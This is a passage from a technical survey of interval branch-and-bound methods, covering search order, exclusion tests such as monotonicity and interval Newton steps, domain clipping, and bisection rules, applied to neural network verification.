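with another such constant K₂, if the function has only finitely many isolated extrema. This formula has a natural reading. Halving every side of a box creates 2ⁿ smaller boxes, the logarithm counts the rounds of halving, and K₂ reflects how many boxes remain relevant in each round. With four variables and K₁/ε equal to a million, uniform subdivision takes a trillion evaluations and the search about 320 · K₂. Extra accuracy has become cheap, but the cost still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

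The assumption about isolated extrema is essential. Take (x − y)², written as x² − 2xy + y², on [1, 2] × [1, 2]. Its minimum is 0 all along the diagonal. If a box contains the stretch of the diagonal from (a, a) to (a + h, a + h), its natural lower bound is at most

a² − 2(a + h)² + a² = −4ah − 2h²,

which is below −4h because a is at least 1. To raise every bound to −ε, each box must cover a stretch shorter than ε/4, so the search needs more than 4/ε boxes just for the diagonal. The number of boxes now grows at least in proportion to 1/ε instead of its logarithm. ReLU networks can have minima like this, since a network may be constant on one of its linear pieces.

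### In what sense best-first is optimal

Ibraev states a theorem about a version of the algorithm that runs until its list is empty. This version moves a box to a list of results once the interval for f on that box is no wider than ε. It also reduces U whenever the upper end of such an interval is below U. Under these rules, best-first search never cuts a box whose lower bound exceeds f* + ε.

The proof has two cases. If a box containing a minimizer is still on the working list, its lower bound is at most f*, so the algorithm will take that box or one with a smaller bound. Otherwise, every box containing a minimizer is among the results. The interval for such a box starts at or below f* and has width at most ε, so its upper end, and therefore U, is at most f* + ε. The cut-off test then rules out every box with a lower bound above f* + ε.

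No other search order can do much better than best-first. If the inclusion function is isotonic, every order has to split all the boxes in the subdivision tree that have a lower bound of at most f* and an interval wider than ε, because even knowing f* in advance would not rule them out. Best-first search can therefore make unnecessary splits only in boxes with lower bounds between f* and f* + ε, which Ibraev reports are few in practice.

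The theorem counts boxes, which is not the same as counting seconds. On difficult problems the list can hold millions of boxes, and Tapamo Kahou found that a program may spend most of its time managing it. An alternative rule takes the box with the largest value of

(U − l) / (u − l),

where [l, u] is the interval for f on the box. The motivation is that a large box may have the smallest lower bound merely because its interval is loose. In Tapamo Kahou's tests, this rule was slightly faster than best-first on some problems, apparently because it kept the list shorter.

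The theorem also assumes that the boxes and their bounds don't depend on the order. In *Node Selection Strategies in Interval Branch and Bound Algorithms*, Neveu, Trombettoni and Araya (2016) study a case where they do. Their program handles constrained problems and shrinks each box by removing points that violate a constraint or can't improve on U. Finding a good U early makes later boxes smaller, so it is worth looking for one even in a box that doesn't have the smallest lower bound. One of their rules chooses at random between the box with the smallest lower bound and the box with the smallest upper bound. Another keeps best-first search but follows each chosen box with a quick descent through its most promising halves. Both gave better results than plain best-first search on difficult constrained problems.

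### When the threshold is fixed

Neveu and colleagues divide branch-and-bound into a phase that finds the optimal solution and a phase that proves it optimal. The order in which boxes are processed matters only in the first phase, because the second has to process all the remaining boxes anyway. A verifier trying to prove f ≥ c starts with the threshold c, so if the property is true, the whole run resembles the second phase.

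If the bound on a box and the place where the verifier cuts it depend only on the box and the cuts that led to it, then every search order that finishes the proof processes the same boxes. The verifier must process the original box and both halves of any box whose bound is below c. A box with a bound of at least c needs no further work. These rules determine the set of boxes regardless of order. The argument also applies to verifiers that split on neurons, and it doesn't require isotonic bounds.

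Search order matters for a minimizer because U, the best upper bound on the minimum found so far, changes during the run. An order that finds a small U early can discard boxes that another order would split before its U was small enough to discard them. Order can also matter for a verifier that carries information between branches, for instance by choosing splits according to how well earlier ones worked elsewhere.

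If the property is false, the verifier can stop at the first counterexample, and the order in which it processes boxes can make a large difference. For the example network, the property f ≥ 10 is false. With the same cuts as before and a test of f at each midpoint, best-first search finds a counterexample after five cuts, at (4.25, 1.25), where f = 9.25. Oldest-first search finds the same point after seven cuts.

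Depth-first search takes the most recently created box, so its performance depends on which half of each bisected side it takes first. If it takes the lower half first, it also needs five cuts. If it takes the upper half first, it moves into the corner (6, 1), where f is exactly 10, and never finds a counterexample. Every box at that corner has a lower bound below 10, but all the midpoints tested on the way have values above 10. In exact arithmetic the search would continue forever, leaving the box [4, 5] × [1, 3], which contains many counterexamples, unexamined on the list.

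### Memory and parallel work

Depth-first search has the advantage of needing less memory. With bisection to a depth of 20, it never stores more than 21 boxes, whereas an oldest-first search may have to store about a million. Neveu and colleagues note that the memory needed for best-first search can also grow exponentially, and that the optimization program Baron temporarily switches to depth-first search when memory runs short. Tapamo Kahou starts with best-first search and switches to depth-first once the list begins to shrink, which suggests that U is already close to f*.

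When a property is true, a verifier does the same work to prove it in any search order. This makes depth-first search attractive because it needs much less storage, but nobody knows beforehand whether the property is true.

On parallel hardware, a minimizer that bisects the thousand best boxes at once will usually bisect some that a one-at-a-time search would have discarded after finding a better U. A verifier proving a true property wastes no work by using batches, because it must eventually bisect every unsettled box. But it needs enough boxes to keep the processors busy, and a strict depth-first search supplies only two new ones at a time. A compromise is to process the k best boxes in each round. With k = 1 this is best-first search, and with unlimited k it processes the whole list in every round.

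### Box order in neural verifiers

Early descriptions of branch-and-bound for networks did not specify the order in which to process subproblems. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) uses a function called "pick_out" to choose the next subproblem and mentions that the choice could be based on earlier bounds. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which verifies control systems containing networks, defines the method using a set of subproblems and also does not specify an order.

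One line of work orders subproblems by how likely they are to contain a counterexample. In *Eager Falsification for Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Guo, Wan and colleagues do this for image classifiers by creating one subproblem for each wrong class and starting with the class that the network seems most likely to confuse with the right one. This made four existing verifiers up to 218 times faster. But if the network is robust, the verifier still has to check every class.

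Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, order the subproblems within the search tree. Their verifier, ABONN, splits on neurons and gives each unsettled subproblem the score

λ · depth/K + (1 − λ) · p/p_min.

Here depth is the number of splits so far, K is the number of neurons in the network, and p is the lower bound on the output, defined so that the property requires a positive value. An unsettled subproblem has a negative p, and dividing by p_min scales it to between 0 and 1, with the lowest bounds scoring highest. The score includes depth because bounds are tighter after more splits, so a negative bound deep in the tree is more likely to indicate a real counterexample.

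With λ = 0, ranking by this score gives the Moore–Skelboe order. ABONN uses λ = 0.5, but depth still usually has little effect on the score. In a network with 6,756 neurons, ten splits add less than 0.001. ABONN departs further from best-first search by giving a bonus to branches it has seldom visited, a technique from Monte Carlo tree search. Without the bonus, ABONN did slightly better in one of three sets of tests and worse in the other two.

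Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, use the same score in a verifier called Oliva. Its greedy variant always expands the subproblem with the highest score. Another variant, based on simulated annealing, makes more random choices early in the run. They compared Oliva with a first-in-first-out search that used the same bounds and the same rule for choosing neurons, so the difference between the two comes from the order. The table gives the number of problems each verifier solved within 1,000 seconds:

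| Network | Problems | First-in-first-out | Greedy Oliva | alpha-beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two layers | 100 | 96 | 95 | 87 |
| MNIST, four layers | 78 | 65 | 67 | 44 |
| CIFAR-10, base | 173 | 42 | 154 | 58 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 143 | 33 | 92 | 55 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 196 | 40 | 131 | 63 |

Search order made almost no difference on the MNIST networks, which classify handwritten digits, but a large difference on the CIFAR-10 networks, which classify small photographs. The median speedup over first-in-first-out search was 2.2 and the largest was 81. In the worst case, greedy Oliva took about fifty times as long. The comparison with alpha-beta-CROWN is less informative because the tests ran on an eight-core processor, while that verifier is designed to bound many subproblems at once on a graphics processor.

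Both papers report the clearest gains on violated properties, which is consistent with the argument about fixed thresholds. The first-in-first-out search tests only the points that its bounding step returns as possible counterexamples. A verifier that runs a gradient attack first might find many of the same counterexamples without reordering the search, so the benefit of reordering could be smaller in practice.

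On the two-layer MNIST network, Fukuda and colleagues found that ABONN and the first-in-first-out search took almost the same time to prove true properties. On the deep CIFAR-10 network ABONN was faster, which surprised them. They suggest that ABONN's search order led to better neuron selection. But their neuron-selection rule, as they define it, depends only on the subproblem, so both searches would have to process the same subproblems. Either the rule as implemented uses information from other branches, or the speedup has a different cause.

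By the citation test, neural verification researchers reinvented best-first order. Fukuda and colleagues cite work on Monte Carlo tree search and neural verification but nothing from interval optimization, and Zhang and colleagues take the score from that earlier paper. The idea could also have come from integer programming, where choosing the subproblem with the best bound is common.

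## Tests that discard or shrink a box without splitting it

Exclusion tests can reduce the number of boxes a verifier needs to prove a true property, whereas the order in which it processes them usually doesn't affect that number. These tests remove a box, or part of one, without bisecting it, even when its lower bound is too loose to settle it. The cut-off test uses only function values, but most of the others use derivatives.

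The classic collection is the algorithm that Hansen (1980), in *Global Optimization Using Interval Analysis*, designed for functions with continuous second derivatives. It processes each box as follows:

1. Check whether f is monotone in some variable on the box.
2. Check whether f is non-convex everywhere on the box.
3. Shrink the box with two methods. One removes points where f exceeds the best value found so far, and the other removes points where the gradient can't be zero.
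4. If the longest side is still more than 75% of its original length, bisect the box.

The algorithm thus bisects a box only as a last resort. Hansen tried it on the three-hump camel function, which has two variables, three local minima and two saddle points. Starting from [−2, 4] × [−2, 4], it located the global minimum to within 10⁻⁴ in 16 steps, processing one box per step. From a starting box two million units wide, it took only 46 steps.

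### Monotonicity and concavity

At a minimizer in the interior of the domain, the first derivative of a smooth function is zero and the second derivative is not negative. If interval arithmetic proves that either condition fails everywhere on a box, the box contains no such minimizer. The function f(x) = x⁴ − 4x² on [−1, 4] from the first section has derivatives f′(x) = 4x³ − 8x and f″(x) = 12x² − 8. Its minimum is −4, at x = √2. Their natural extensions on four pieces of the domain are:

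| Piece | f′ | f″ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, −0.9] | [3.2, 5.084] | [1.72, 4] | Reduce to the point −1 |
| [−0.5, 0.5] | [−4.5, 4.5] | [−8, −5] | Discard: concave |
| [1.2, 1.6] | [−5.888, 6.784] | [9.28, 22.72] | Keep |
| [3, 4] | [76, 232] | [100, 184] | Discard: increasing |

With several variables, the monotonicity test bounds each partial derivative and succeeds if at least one of the resulting intervals excludes 0. Hansen's second-derivative test bounds ∂²f/∂xᵢ² for each variable and discards the box if one of these intervals is entirely negative. Kearfott calls it the concavity test and says that better versions would be desirable, because it misses many non-convex functions. For example, x² + y² + 4xy has positive second derivatives in x and in y, but it decreases away from the origin along the line y = −x.

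### The domain boundary

A minimizer on the boundary of the domain need not have a zero derivative. On [−1, −0.9], the function above is increasing, so its smallest value there is at −1, the left end of the whole domain. The test must keep that point unless the best value found so far is lower than f(−1) = −3. On [3, 4], the smallest value is at 3, which is an interior point of the domain. Since f is lower just to the left of 3, the test can discard the whole piece.

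A program that ignores this distinction can miss the minimum entirely. If the domain were [−1, 1], the minimum would be −3, at both endpoints. The only point there with f′ = 0 is the local maximum at 0, so a program that kept only stationary points would discard both minimizers.

For several variables, Hansen's rule is that if ∂f/∂xᵢ is positive on a box, only the face where xᵢ is smallest can contain a minimizer, and only if that face contains boundary points of the domain. This rule keeps some faces that could be discarded. If the face is not at the domain's lower limit for xᵢ, no point on it can be a minimizer, because we can lower f by reducing xᵢ a little further, even from a point that is on the boundary because of some other variable.

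The concavity test and the Newton method described below can't remove boundary points. Hansen considers treating the faces of the domain as separate boxes of lower dimension, but each face has lower-dimensional faces too, and an n-dimensional box has 2ⁿ corners. It is usually better to leave the boundary attached and apply the other tests to it. In the computational experiments, Hansen avoids the problem by assuming that the minimizer is in the interior.

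A verifier can't assume that the minimum lies in the interior of the starting box. An optimizer's starting box is often just a region large enough to contain the answer, but a verifier's input box is part of the property being checked. If the network is linear over a box, its minimum over that box is at a corner.

### The interval Newton step

The piece [1.2, 1.6] passes both tests because it contains the minimizer √2. We can still shrink it, using an interval version of Newton's method to solve f′(x) = 0. If c is the midpoint of the box X and F″ is an inclusion function for f″, the new box is

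N(X) = (c − f′(c) / F″(X)) ∩ X.

By the mean value theorem, every zero of f′ in X is also in N(X). Here c = 1.4 and f′(c) = −0.224, so the step gives

1.4 + 0.224 / [9.28, 22.72] ≈ [1.4098, 1.4242].

The width has fallen from 0.4 to about 0.014. A second step reduces it to less than 0.0001, whereas bisection would need about twelve steps to get from 0.4 to that width.

If N(X) is empty, the Newton step also proves that f′ has no zero in X. If N(X) is in the interior of X, as in this example, the step proves that f′ has exactly one zero in X.

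To see why, suppose F″(X) = [m, M] with m > 0, and f′(c) > 0. (The other cases are similar.) The left end of N(X) is then a = c − f′(c)/m. Between a and c, f′ rises by at least m·(c − a), which equals f′(c). So f′(a) is at most 0, and f′ must have a zero in [a, c]. This is the only zero in X because f′ is increasing throughout X.

For several variables, Ratz, in *New Results on Gap-Treating Techniques in Extended Interval Newton Gauss-Seidel Steps*, gives the usual form of the method. Let H be an interval matrix containing all values of the second derivatives on the box, and let R be an ordinary matrix that approximately inverts the midpoint of H. Set A = R·H and b = R·∇f(c), and start with z equal to the box. Then update one coordinate at a time:

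zᵢ := (cᵢ − (bᵢ + Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · (zⱼ − cⱼ)) / Aᵢᵢ) ∩ zᵢ, where the sum runs over all j other than i.

Multiplying by R makes A close to the identity matrix on small boxes, so each equation depends mainly on its own variable. The name "Gauss–Seidel" refers to using each improved interval immediately in later updates. The statements about no zero and exactly one zero also hold in this form.

If Aᵢᵢ contains 0, the division produces two unbounded intervals with a gap between them. Hansen's worked example is the camel function on [0, 1] × [0, 1], where A₁₁ is about [−28.3, 30.3]. The Newton step shows that no stationary point has x₁ between 0.353 and 0.638, so it removes the middle of the box and leaves two pieces. Splitting at a gap in every coordinate could leave 2ⁿ pieces, so Hansen uses only the one, two or three largest gaps. Ratz also tests a scheme that uses every gap as soon as it appears and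 leaves at most n + 1 boxes.

### Solving an inequality one coordinate at a time

Hansen's other shrinking method removes points where f exceeds the best value U. It expands f to second order around the midpoint c, with intervals for the second derivatives, and requires the result to be at most U. To find the possible values of one coordinate, it replaces the other coordinates with their intervals, which leaves a quadratic inequality in that coordinate with interval coefficients.

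In the camel example, with U = 0.1, this rules out x₁ between about 0.45 and 0.71. Combined with the Newton gap, it leaves x₁ in [0, 0.353] or [0.712, 1]. Hansen's formulas are correct, but the printed gap is larger, from 0.40 to 0.93, because the calculation put the roots twice as far from the midpoint as they should be. The text also gives U = 0.2, but the printed coefficients correspond to U = 0.1.

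For functions with only first derivatives, Hansen suggests the linear inequality

f(c) + G(X) · (y − c) ≤ U,

where G(X) is an interval vector that contains the gradient everywhere on the box. Hansen found this less efficient than the quadratic version on small problems and didn't know how the two would compare for large n.

The linear version works on the example network, f(x, y) = relu(2x + 3y) − relu(x − y) on [4, 6] × [1, 5]. As computed earlier, its value at the midpoint (5, 3) is 17 and its gradient lies in [1, 2] × [3, 4]. Suppose the search has already found f(5, 1) = 9. Any point at least as good must satisfy

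17 + [1, 2]·(x − 5) + [3, 4]·(y − 3) ≤ 9

for some choice of numbers from the two intervals. The y term is never below −8, so x can be at most 5. The x term is never below −2, so 4·(y − 3) must be at most −6, and y can be at most 1.5. The box shrinks to [4, 5] × [1, 1.5], one sixteenth of its original area, without being cut in two.

We can get a tighter box by using the structure of the network. Since relu(x − y) is the larger of 0 and x − y, f is the smaller of 2x + 3y and x + 4y. On this box 2x + 3y is at least 11, so f ≤ 9 means x + 4y ≤ 9. Setting y to its smallest value, 1, gives x ≤ 5, and setting x to its smallest value, 4, gives y ≤ 1.25. The new box, [4, 5] × [1, 1.25], is the smallest one that contains all points with f ≤ 9.

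Interval analysts call such a procedure a contractor. A contractor for a set S takes a box X and returns a box inside X that contains every point of X ∩ S. In the last example, S is the set where f ≤ 9. The returned box may be X itself. If it is empty, X contains no point of S. A program can apply several contractors in any order, because none of them removes a point that belongs to all of their sets.

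Puranik and Sahinidis (2017), in *Domain reduction techniques for global NLP and MINLP optimization*, trace the idea through mathematical programming, constraint programming and artificial intelligence as well as interval analysis. Its names include bounds tightening, range reduction and domain filtering. Puranik and Sahinidis distinguish reductions that remove infeasible points from those that remove feasible but suboptimal ones. A minimizer that requires f ≤ U removes suboptimal points, whereas a verifier searching for a point with f < c removes infeasible ones, because every counterexample must satisfy that inequality.

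### Monotone inputs in ReLU networks

On the example network, the monotonicity test solves the whole problem. Both partial derivatives are positive on [4, 6] × [1, 5], so the minimum is f(4, 1) = 8, at the corner where x and y are smallest. Finding this exact bound takes one gradient calculation and one evaluation of the network, whereas bisection with the natural extension approaches 8 but never reaches it.

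In ReluVal, Wang and colleagues use a weaker version of the test. If the output is monotone in some input, ReluVal replaces that input's range with its two endpoints and checks both. If neither endpoint allows a violation, no value in between does. In the example, this means checking all four corners, where f is 8, 10, 23 and 26. For a property of the form f ≥ c, one corner is enough, because the signs of the derivatives show where f is smallest. With k monotone inputs, checking both endpoints of each produces 2ᵏ cases instead of one.

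The argument about endpoints applies to a single output and can fail for properties that compare two outputs, even if both are monotone. For example, let y₀ = x/2 + relu(x − 1/2) and y₁ = x on [0, 1]. Both outputs increase with x, and they are equal at x = 0 and x = 1, so y₀ ≥ y₁ holds at both endpoints. At x = 1/2, however, y₀ is 1/4 and y₁ is 1/2. The endpoint argument requires the difference y₀ − y₁ to be monotone. A verifier that adds the comparison to the network as an extra layer, as Bunel and colleagues do, can test this difference directly.

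Wang and colleagues give no source for the monotonicity step, so by the citation test they reinvented it.

### Could a verifier delete monotone boxes?

Hansen's test goes further than ReluVal's because it discards a monotone box in the interior of the domain without checking any endpoint. Such a box may contain violations, so a verifier may not be able to do the same.

The test can be used to verify that a smooth network satisfies f(x) ≥ c throughout the domain. If f(x) < c at some point, the global minimum is also below c, so every global minimizer violates the property. The test never deletes a global minimizer, provided that it handles the domain boundary correctly. Therefore, if the search ends with every box either proved safe or deleted, the property holds throughout the domain.

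In a ReLU network, a minimizer can lie on a kink, where there is no gradient. The generalized gradient is used there instead. It is the set of gradients of all the linear pieces that meet at the point, along with their weighted averages. At an interior minimizer, this set must contain the zero vector. Deleting a box is therefore safe if the computed gradient intervals cover every linear piece that touches the box, including pieces that meet it only along a face.

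ReluVal's gradient intervals don't guarantee this. Wang and colleagues assign a neuron the derivative 1 if its lower bound is at least 0, the derivative 0 if its upper bound is at most 0, and the interval [0, 1] otherwise. Hansen's test can then go wrong, for example on |x| = relu(x) + relu(−x) when the domain [−1, 1] is cut at 0. On [0, 1] the rule gives a derivative of 1, and the left end of this piece is an interior point of the domain, so the test would delete the piece. On [−1, 0] the derivative is −1, and the test would delete that piece too. A verifier would then report that |x| ≥ 0.1 on the whole domain, which is false at 0.

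This doesn't make ReluVal unsound, because ReluVal checks the endpoints and would find the violation at 0. A verifier that deleted boxes would need to change the rule so that a neuron whose range only touches 0 also gets the derivative range [0, 1]. On [0, 1] the derivative of |x| would then lie in [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1], and the test would keep the box.

A deleted box can't contain the worst violation in the domain, but it may still contain other violations. For the false property f ≥ 10 of the example network, the test would delete [4.5, 5] × [1.2, 1.4], where f is as low as 9.3. The verifier could still determine whether the property holds on the whole domain, but it couldn't list deleted boxes as verified. Deletion would therefore be incompatible with ReluVal's optional mode that reports safe sub-boxes.

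The technique has been available for neural networks since 2009, when de Weerdt, Chu and Mulder used it in *Neural Network Output Optimization Using Interval Analysis* to find a network's largest output. They were motivated by reinforcement learning, where a network estimates the value of each possible action and the controller must select the best one. Their program deletes boxes whose derivative interval excludes 0, with exceptions for each variable at the border of the domain. It also shrinks boxes using first derivatives and the best value found so far.

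De Weerdt and colleagues studied networks with tanh or radial basis functions, which are smooth, so the problem with kinks doesn't arise. They credit interval analysis to Moore, but their program is an optimizer, not a verifier. No neural network verifier appears to use this version of the test, which deletes monotone boxes.

### Second derivatives in a network

The interval Newton step is of little use in a ReLU network. On each linear piece, the gradient is constant and all second derivatives are zero. The monotonicity test already rules out an interior minimizer on any piece with a nonzero gradient, and where the gradient is zero, every point is stationary, so Newton's method can't narrow the search. At a kink the gradient jumps, so no finite interval can bound its rate of change. The concavity test never succeeds either, because it requires a negative second derivative.

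A ReLU network does offer something better on boxes without unstable neurons. There f is a linear function a·x + d, and its minimum over a box with midpoint m and half-widths eᵢ is

a·m + d − Σᵢ |aᵢ|·eᵢ.

This is the value at the corner determined by the signs of *a*. Newton's method speeds up the last stage of the search for a minimizer, when the boxes are small. In a ReLU network, the formula finishes a stable box in one calculation, but it doesn't help at an isolated interior minimizer, which always lies on a kink. Every box around that minimizer has an unstable neuron, however small the box is, unless a cut passes through the kink.

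Proving that a stationary point exists is also less useful to a verifier. To disprove a property, a verifier only has to evaluate the network at a counterexample, using outward rounding if necessary. Kearfott explains that existence proofs matter when an optimization problem has equality constraints, because rounding generally prevents evaluation alone from confirming that a point satisfies them exactly.

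All of Hansen's tests can still be applied to networks with smooth activations. Consider the network f(x) = tanh(x − 1) − tanh(x + 1) on [−0.2, 0.3]. The natural interval extension bounds f″ within [0.71, 2.03], and f′ is about 0.064 at the midpoint, 0.05. One interval Newton step shrinks the box to within [−0.04, 0.02] and proves that it contains exactly one stationary point, which is at 0.

The method scales poorly because a network with n inputs has an n × n matrix of second derivatives, and every box needs intervals for all of them. De Weerdt and colleagues note that in radial basis networks each further derivative contains more occurrences of the inputs, which makes the dependency problem worse. Their own contraction step is called a "Newton step" but requires only first derivatives.

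### Clipping the input box

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) added a contractor called domain clipping to alpha-beta-CROWN, a leading neural verifier. The verifier already computes a linear function that lies below the network's output throughout the box. Verifiers had typically used only this function's minimum, to decide whether the box was settled. Domain clipping also uses the function itself. The property holds wherever the function is at least c, so the verifier can remove that region even if the rest of the box remains unsettled.

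In the example network, the unstable neuron's input x − y lies in [−1, 5], and the line above its relu is 5(x − y + 1)/6. Subtracting this from 2x + 3y gives

f(x, y) ≥ (7x + 23y − 5)/6.

The minimum of the right-hand side is about 7.67, at (4, 1), which isn't enough to prove f ≥ 8. But any point that violates the property must satisfy 7x + 23y < 53. Since y is at least 1, x must be below 4.29, and since x is at least 4, y must be below 1.09. On the clipped box, x − y is always positive, so no neuron is unstable and f is x + 4y. Its minimum there is 8, which proves the property without bisection.

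Zhou and colleagues give the general formula. For an inequality a·x + d ≤ 0, the limit on xᵢ is

(−d − Σⱼ min(aⱼxⱼ)) / aᵢ,

where the sum runs over all j other than i and each minimum is over the current range of xⱼ. The result is a new upper limit if aᵢ is positive and a new lower limit if aᵢ is negative. One pass through the coordinates gives the smallest possible box. The reason is that each limit depends only on the ends of the other intervals where aⱼxⱼ is smallest, and clipping moves only the opposite ends.

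With several inequalities, one pass may not shrink the box as far as possible. On [0, 1] × [0, 1], the conditions y ≤ x/2 and x ≤ y allow only the point (0, 0). Each pass of clipping with the first condition and then the second halves the box's width and height, so the box never shrinks to that point.

Zhou and colleagues call this method relaxed clipping. Their stronger version, complete clipping, uses the inequality itself when it recomputes the bounds of individual neurons. Clipping the example box for f ≤ 9 gives x ≤ 5.15 and y ≤ 1.35, so the neuron 2x + 3y can reach about 14.3. Using the inequality 7x + 23y ≤ 59 directly lowers that maximum to 13.3.

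For one inequality, complete clipping solves a linear program with a single dual variable, the penalty for violating the inequality. The dual objective is concave and piecewise linear, so complete clipping can find the maximum by sorting the n breakpoints, which takes about n log n operations. For several inequalities, it adjusts one penalty at a time. Each round of this took 0.0028 seconds, compared with 2.47 seconds for a commercial solver limited to ten iterations.

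The verifier also clips after bisecting a box instead of before, applying the parent's inequality to each half separately. The table shows the number of subproblems, in millions, and the total time in seconds for three benchmarks on which the verifier uses input bisection:

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping after bisection | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (acasxu) | 7.15 (281 s) | 2.56 (150 s) | 1.53 (169 s) |
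| Stability of controllers (lsnc) | 142.3 (115 s) | 66.4 (98 s) | 5.3 (84 s) |
| Computer systems (nn4sys) | 4.44 (1,581 s) | 2.30 (1,166 s) | 2.14 (2,846 s) |

Both versions reduce the number of subproblems considerably, but complete clipping takes longer per subproblem, and on nn4sys it raised the total time by 80%. The counts are better evidence than the times, because the entry without clipping is marked as a competition result and may have been run on different hardware. With clipping, the verifier proved only one more property within the time limit on acasxu and no more on the other two.

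The benefit was clearer on harder control problems with a three-day time limit. For a model of a quadrotor moving in two dimensions, the verifier didn't finish without clipping. It took 58 hours with relaxed clipping and 22 hours with complete clipping. When Zhou and colleagues enlarged the region to be verified, the verifier finished only with complete clipping, after 29 hours.

Relaxed clipping solves a linear inequality one coordinate at a time, as Hansen described in 1980, but with numbers instead of intervals as coefficients. It also solves a problem from Puranik and Sahinidis's survey, which is to minimize and maximize each variable subject to linear relaxations of the constraints. They report that solvers usually do this only at the start of a search or for a few variables, because the linear programs take a lot of computation. Relaxed clipping uses a closed formula instead, which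 is fast enough to apply to every box.

Zhou and colleagues call their inequalities "box-consistency constraints". In interval constraint programming, a box is box-consistent if no side can be shortened by considering one constraint and one variable at a time. They give no source for the term, and none of their 79 references is to work on interval optimization or contractors. The predecessor they name is Contract-Simple, a procedure from *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* by Bak, Tran and colleagues. It uses one output inequality to shrink a zonotope, which is the image of a box under a linear map plus a shift. By the citation test, domain clipping counts as a reinvention, although the idea could also have come from mathematical programming.

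## Choosing which side of a box to bisect

When the tests don't settle a box, the algorithm must choose a side to bisect. The choice can determine whether a proof succeeds. In the example network, f(x, y) = relu(2x + 3y) − relu(x − y) on [4, 6] × [1, 5], bisecting x once proves f ≥ 7 with the natural extension, but the lower bound stays at 6 however many times y alone is bisected. Trying every sequence of cuts would take too long, so most algorithms score each input and bisect the side with the highest score.

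### Four rules

Csendes and Ratz (1997), in *Subdivision Direction Selection in Interval Methods for Global Optimization*, study four scores. Let wᵢ be the width of side i, and let [aᵢ, bᵢ] be an interval that contains every value of ∂f/∂xᵢ on the box. The scores are:

- Rule A, widest side: wᵢ
- Rule B, Hansen–Walster: (bᵢ − aᵢ) · wᵢ
- Rule C, smear: max(|aᵢ|, |bᵢ|) · wᵢ
- Rule D, relative width: wᵢ divided by the smallest absolute value on side i, or just wᵢ if the side contains 0

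Ties go to the input with the lowest number.

Moore and Skelboe bisected the widest side. The relative-width rule is meant to limit rounding error. Larger machine numbers lie further apart, so the rule avoids bisecting sides that are far from zero.

Ratz derived rule C from the mean value form. The original score is the width of that form's term for input i, [aᵢ, bᵢ] · (Xᵢ − cᵢ), where cᵢ is the midpoint of side Xᵢ. This width equals max(|aᵢ|, |bᵢ|) · wᵢ. The scores add up to the width of the mean value form, so the rule cuts the side that contributes most to it. In the example network the scores are 2 · 2 = 4 for x and 4 · 4 = 16 for y, and their sum is 20, the width of [7, 27].

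Hansen and Walster instead wanted to find the input that changes f the most while the others stay at their midpoints, and they used rule B as an approximation. The approximation can be poor, because an input's score is 0 whenever f is linear in it, however steep the slope. The score makes more sense as a measure of error, because the excess of the mean value form is at most the sum of all the rule B scores, by the argument that gave the form order 2.

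The two rules usually agree on boxes that have passed the monotonicity test. Every derivative interval on such a box contains 0, so bᵢ − aᵢ = |aᵢ| + |bᵢ|, and the Hansen–Walster score is between one and two times the smear.

Csendes and Ratz constructed a function on which the four rules differ:

0.1 · ((1 − x₁)² + sin 10x₁) + (11 − x₂)² + sin 10x₂ on [0, 2] × [10, 12].

The sides are equally long, but x₂ affects the function ten times as strongly as x₁. The natural extensions of the derivatives are [−1.2, 1.2] and [−12, 12], which give these scores:

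| Rule | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Side to cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, widest side | 2 | 2 | x₁ (tie) |
| B, Hansen–Walster | 4.8 | 48 | x₂ |
| C, smear | 2.4 | 24 | x₂ |
| D, relative width | 2 | 0.2 | x₁ |

After ten bisections, the algorithm had discarded none of the box with the widest-side rule. It had discarded the most with Rules B and C.

### Smear and systems of equations

The name "smear" comes from equation solving. Kearfott and Novoa (1990), in *INTBIS, a Portable Interval Newton/Bisection Package*, describe a program that finds all solutions of n equations in n unknowns within a box. For each variable, it takes the largest absolute partial derivative over the box and over all the equations, and multiplies it by the width of the side. As Kearfott writes the formula in 1997,

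sⱼ = max over k of |Jₖⱼ| · wⱼ,

where Jₖⱼ is an interval for the derivative (or slope) of equation k with respect to variable j. The program bisects the side with the largest sⱼ, a choice known as maximal smear. With only one function there is nothing to maximize over, and the formula becomes rule C.

Kearfott and Novoa remark that the choice "introduces an implicit scaling". If we measure a distance in meters instead of kilometers, the side becomes a thousand times wider and the derivative a thousand times smaller, so the smear stays the same, but which side is widest may change.

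The collision-avoidance networks show how much this can matter. *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* (Rubies-Royo, Calandra and colleagues, 2019) lists the input ranges for each property. For one property, the distance to the intruder runs from 0 to 60,760, two speeds have ranges of 1,100 and 1,200, and two angles run from −π to π. In these units, the widest-side rule would halve the distance 14 times and each speed 8 times before it cut an angle. That is 30 cuts on every branch, or about a billion boxes if none can be discarded along the way. Rescaling the inputs to similar ranges avoids this, but then the choice of side depends on the rescaling.

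### Balanced rules

A rule that keeps ignoring one side may prevent the search from converging. Csendes and Ratz call a rule balanced if it cuts every side of nonzero width infinitely often in any infinite sequence of nested boxes the search produces. They prove that in best-first search with the cut-off and monotonicity tests, the width of the box at the front of the list goes to 0 if and only if the rule is balanced. They assume isotonic inclusion functions whose intervals shrink to a point as the box does, and a global minimizer where the gradient is zero.

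All the widths go to 0 exactly when the rule halves every side infinitely often, since a side cut only finitely often keeps a positive width. With a balanced rule, the interval for f on the front box therefore converges to the minimum f*, and the boxes approach global minimizers.

An unbalanced rule can still find the minimum if f equals f* all along the sides it leaves uncut. Csendes and Ratz give the example x₁²x₂⁴ on [0, 1] × [0, 1]. The smears are 2 for x₁ and 4 for x₂, so the algorithm cuts x₂. On [0, 1] × [0, h] they are 2h⁴ and 4h⁴, so it cuts x₂ again at every step. The boxes converge to the whole segment [0, 1] × {0}, where the function equals its minimum, 0, everywhere.

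The widest-side and relative-width rules are balanced. If either rule stopped selecting a side, that side's score would stay fixed while the scores of the sides still being bisected went to 0, so the rule would eventually select that side.

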